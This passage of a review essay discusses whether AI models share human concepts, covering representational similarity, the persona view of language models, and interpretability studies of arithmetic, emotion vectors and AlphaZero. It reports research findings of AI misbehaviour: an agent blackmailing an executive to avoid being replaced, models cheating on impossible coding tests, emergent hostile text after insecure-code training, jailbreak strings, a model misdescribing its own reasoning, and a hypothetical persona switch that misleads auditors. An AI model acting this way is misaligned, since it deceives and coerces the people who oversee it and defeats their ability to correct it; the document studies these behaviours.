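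Even the fixed-layer result depends on how researchers scale the numbers beforehand. In one family, another ordinary scaling method reversed the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these trends.

Shi and colleagues are also doubtful about the global links. About 88% of the links that vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. Their reply to Koepke and colleagues is less damaging. They say that a larger pool makes the test finer, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. But that fits Koepke and colleagues' claim that the agreement is coarse, and networks of the same kind do much better on the finer test.

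Shi and colleagues also found that vision and language models order some distances differently, rather than merely stretching them differently. Allowing for any stretching that preserves their order explained only about 0.1% more of the difference than a straight-line conversion did.

### Agreement with each other and agreement with the world

We could not work out what two networks represent from their similarity alone, even if it were perfect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs in response to dogs, and also to horses in poor light. It might mean "dog" and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse". If two networks shared this state exactly, their similarity score would be the same either way. Landau and Keren think researchers also need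 to study how the rest of the network uses the state.

A more practical objection is that the networks learn from the same people, who choose what to photograph and write the captions. Koepke and colleagues say that the agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make their systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

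This objection is serious for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it matters whether systems came to represent the world alike independently or by learning from the same source. It gives less reason to think GPT-3 is alien, since GPT-3 learned from that source too.

One way to test whether networks come to represent the world alike is to use data other than photographs and ordinary writing. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, others as the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, the similarity between these two types, on a measure related to neighbour overlap, was higher than the best scores for vision and language models. Models that take a protein's sequence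 and models that take its structure were more similar still. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model.

These results make it harder to explain all convergence as a product of human culture. The models still had some human influence in common, because many of them learned from simulations built on human physics. For familiar materials, a model's training data affected its representations more than its design did, so models with different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design trained on different datasets.

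On unfamiliar molecules, the materials models mostly performed badly, yet they represented nearly the same information because they all missed the same features. Since models can be similar because of what they all miss, rising similarity is good evidence that they are converging on reality only if they are also getting better at the task.

MACE-OFF was an exception in the other direction. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little similarity to those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think its representation is too specialised, and another model does much better than MACE-OFF on a wider range of molecules. This fits the idea that general ability narrows the choice of representations, though one case isn't enough to establish it. Yudkowsky would also expect some overlap for molecules, so the study doesn't test the concepts he worries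 about most.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Psychologists often study concepts with an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) reports giving this task to two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and collecting 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects. From these choices, the researchers derived 66 dimensions along which the models seemed to compare objects. Many were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern".

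*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites this study as evidence of convergence between models and people, because the dimensions closely matched those derived from human choices. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), models trained on pictures as well as text were more consistent with human choices.

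Both models are now several generations old, but a bigger limitation is that Du and colleagues derived the dimensions from the models' answers. Like the AI that can identify which exam questions pupils find hard, a system that can predict human writing may also predict how people would group a cat, a dog and a lorry, and answer accordingly, even if its internal representations group them differently.

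Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, reached a less comfortable result. They tested the representations inside vision models on three kinds of odd-one-out choice: between broadly different things, between things in the same category, and at the boundary of a category. They then trained the models further on a large set of artificial judgements from another model trained to imitate human ones. The table gives the share of choices that matched the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%.

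| Kind of choice | Vision models | Agreement among people | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

The best models were as good as people at the boundaries of ordinary categories, but they did much worse on broad comparisons, where one barely beat guessing. That model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. These similarities are real, but people don't divide up the living world this way, so the grouping is a modest example of an alien category.

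Vision models match people worst on broad differences, even though Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree best about them. This may be because networks can agree with each other about how scenes look without grouping animals together as people do. Training on language doesn't fully close the gap with people. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and pictures, matched people about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but less well than the models with the further training.

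After that training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals, and the models' representations became more similar to each other. The models also improved at other tasks. Their accuracy at learning a new category from a single example rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, since the human hierarchy seems to be useful for more than imitating human judgements, although people had also chosen the categories in those tests. But if the hierarchy is so useful, it is a little surprising that ordinary training had not already led the models to it.

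## Do human words describe what happens inside a language model?

Researchers can measure how similar two networks are without naming anything that either represents. But predicting what a language model will do, or explaining what it did, requires words, and people made nearly all the available ones to describe each other. People say that a model "knows" a fact, "panics" over a failed test or "lies" about its reasons. Anthropomorphism means describing or predicting something non-human as if it had a human mind, and researchers disagree about how far it is justified for language models.

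### Masks, characters and mental words

A popular image depicts the network behind a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the helpful assistant as a mask it wears. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the full version of this view, in which the network has its own aims and plays the assistant only to serve them. Its psychology may be inscrutable, and it could stop playing the assistant in a situation far from anything in its training. This view goes further than item 33, which is about alien concepts, because it also attributes alien goals to the network.

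Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed a less sinister picture, in which a chatbot continues a text where some character is speaking. It has learned from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews how characters speak. If it starts to write like a rejected lover, it is playing a part that appears in many stories. They offered this as an antidote to anthropomorphism, since we can call the character jealous without believing that the network is. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, noted that this framing lets people use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

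Marks and colleagues at Anthropic build on this idea. They argue that a network first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, because it has to predict text by and about people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human psychology should then help predict the Assistant's behavior, much as it helps predict the behavior of a character in a novel. It may explain little about the network itself, which is more like the novel's author.

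Others think mental words do harm, and some say researchers should stop using them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) take a milder view in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that the terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them narrow the research. For instance, researchers may assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language, or that tests designed for people are right for it.

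The opposite mistake is to hold models to human standards without a good reason. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of it. "Auxiliary oversight" is blaming a model's failure on a lack of ability when the failure has another cause, like assuming a pupil doesn't know history because they failed an exam in a language they could barely read. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is concluding that a model doesn't really have an ability because it succeeds by a method humans don't use.

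These views are surprisingly compatible. The character could be quite human even if the network is quite alien, and the network's alien methods could still amount to real competence.

### How well does the persona view predict?

The best evidence for the persona view comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to put security holes in code that users had asked for, it also began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Neither idea appeared in the coding examples. But a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so training may have shifted the model towards that sort of character. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, although the code was the same.

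Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that supports this explanation. It found an internal pattern that controlled much of this misbehaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made the misbehaviour worse, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour.

Models also make mistakes that no educated person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Some meaningless strings of characters can get a model to comply with requests it normally refuses. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the author rather than the character, just as a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This is plausible, but it makes the persona view hard to refute, because its supporters can treat human-like behaviour as evidence for it and explain strange behaviour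 as a bad performance. Marks and colleagues do say that the view would be weakened by text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message to a reader.

One of their experiments comes closer to a test. In the prompt, a user announces a coin flip that decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a probability puzzle (heads), which it tends to choose when given a choice, or must write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model then continues the user's sentence, so the Assistant isn't speaking. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the network before assistant training usually split about evenly. The result doesn't decide between the shoggoth view and the persona view, since a believer in the shoggoth can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, and a defender of the persona view can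 say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other roles the network plays.

Marks and colleagues also give a case in which knowing the characters would not be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Users would be misled, but an auditor looking for a dishonest character wouldn't find one, because neither Alice nor Bob would be lying.

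It is unclear whether the persona view will stay useful. Reusing a character learned from human writing is an easy way for a network to satisfy its later training, and in one study less than 1% of the features were new after that training. But longer training on tasks unlike anything in human writing could produce goals that belong to no character. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch can't be using a persona, because they have no human characters to draw on.

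### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, reaches its answers. The researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the network out of 30 million "features". Each feature is a pattern that becomes active on certain kinds of text, and the researchers named features by looking at that text. For a given question, they traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

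The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the exact route, the model detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5" because it has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

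The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. But when they traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments to its parameters gave better predictions.

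The persona view accounts for the model's explanation that it carried the 1, since a person would have said the same. But it would be a mistake to trust that explanation as a report on the network, and it would be mechanistic chauvinism to say the model can't add just because it doesn't carry the 1. Its feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also works outside arithmetic exercises. For example, it helps the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

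The model's real method is unfamiliar, but it took only a few sentences to describe, which counts against the broadest reading of item 33's claim about translation. How strongly it does so depends on the cases the researchers could not explain. Their technique gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody knows whether the model handles the other three-quarters with similar methods or with something much harder to put into words.

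### Emotion concepts in a Claude model

Human words for addition are easier to apply to a language model than words for emotions, which depend on having a body and a human life. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the model's internal numbers over these stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, or "vector", for each word.

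The vectors' activity depended on meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

They then altered the vectors while the model played an AI agent at a company in a test. The agent learns from emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They had to use an earlier version of the model because the released one recognised the test too often. With the vectors unaltered, the agent blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to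 zero.

The researchers saw a similar effect on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they adjusted the "desperate" vector from its lowest to its highest setting, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the vector led the model to cheat, but what the model wrote showed no desperation. Someone reading only the text would have missed the cause, and a researcher who refused to use the word "desperate" would have had trouble guessing it.

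None of this shows that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and are partly caused by internal representations of that emotion. They leave open whether the model experiences anything when this happens. They also found clear differences from human emotion. The model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. These vectors mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next stretch of text, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers found no convincing evidence of a lasting mood, though they may have missed a state that the model stores in another form.

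This fits the persona view better than the shoggoth view. The network seems to have learned a representation of desperation to predict desperate people, and then reused it for its own character. But the experiments weren't designed to find any alien motives that might also be present, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect blackmail to involve many other representations, "some human-like and some not".

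### How much do the labels decide?

The emotion study began with human words, so it could only find emotions that people had already named. Its 171 vectors would not have revealed a state that mattered to the model's behaviour but had no counterpart in people. The method produces a vector for every word on the list, even words like "sleepy" that seem an odd fit for software. The vectors varied mainly from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to intense, as human emotions do. This is not very telling, since a simple program that represents words as numbers might have given a similar result, as the researchers acknowledge.

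The blackmail result is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the procedure guaranteed that the vector for "desperate" would make blackmail more likely. But the label can be useful and still fit loosely, since the same vector also became active when the model detected how much of its text allowance it had used, a situation people don't face.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn against using human words this loosely. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages people to forget that the network's category probably differs systematically from ours. They would mark it as a machine concept to remind people that we still have to work out what it means.

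Carlsmith's worry that researchers find the features they can recognise also applies to the evidence for the persona view. Marks and colleagues point out that the representations a model keeps from its early training on human text may be easier to interpret than those it develops later. This would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Chess offers a partial check, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it without human games, by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers. Using a second method that didn't start from human labels, they also found several patterns that people could interpret. So in chess, shared human data can't fully explain the overlap.

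However, the overlap may be weaker in the layers that produce the strongest play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. The study calls the deeper representations "alien". That may be right, but the lower accuracy shows only that human concepts are harder to detect there, not what the network represents instead.

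### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

If an AI has concepts that people lack, people might still be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

Researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a given position with other lines it had considered and judged worse. They searched for a direction in its internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the preferred line, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if another AI that lacked the concept got better at similar positions after seeing examples, and only if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

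The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried again. The researchers gave them no names or definitions for the concepts. In one position, most strong players would use a rook to press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers' nearest label for this concept was manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warned that any label would oversimplify it.

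After the lessons, all four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans and had not just memorised moves. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

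The study is good evidence that people can learn some new concepts even without words for them. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn this way, because the researchers had discarded the candidates that another AI couldn't learn from examples. Many of the new concepts also combined familiar chess ideas, though in ways that break the usual human rules, and that familiarity would have made them easier for a champion to pick up. Other cases have been harder to explain. In 2016 AlphaGo, a related program, surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol with the 37th move of their second game. Nine years later, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that people still didn't understand the general idea behind it.

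Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts. They accept that ordinary language could probably describe any such concept, but the description might be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could hardly form "houseboat". A good new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth using often. Such words might replace descriptions that are accurate but too long, at least for concepts that people can learn.

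Researchers tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Training changed only the numbers that represent each new word. One word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied. Both stood for human ideas that the model had to learn. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and the researchers used it to see what kind of answers the model rated highly.

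Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept is easier than understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn, with help, what is just beyond their present ability. World champions, who had spent their lives on chess, could learn AlphaZero's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine concepts and human understanding to widen as machines outdo people at more tasks, and a new word would be of little use for a concept that no human expert was close to understanding.
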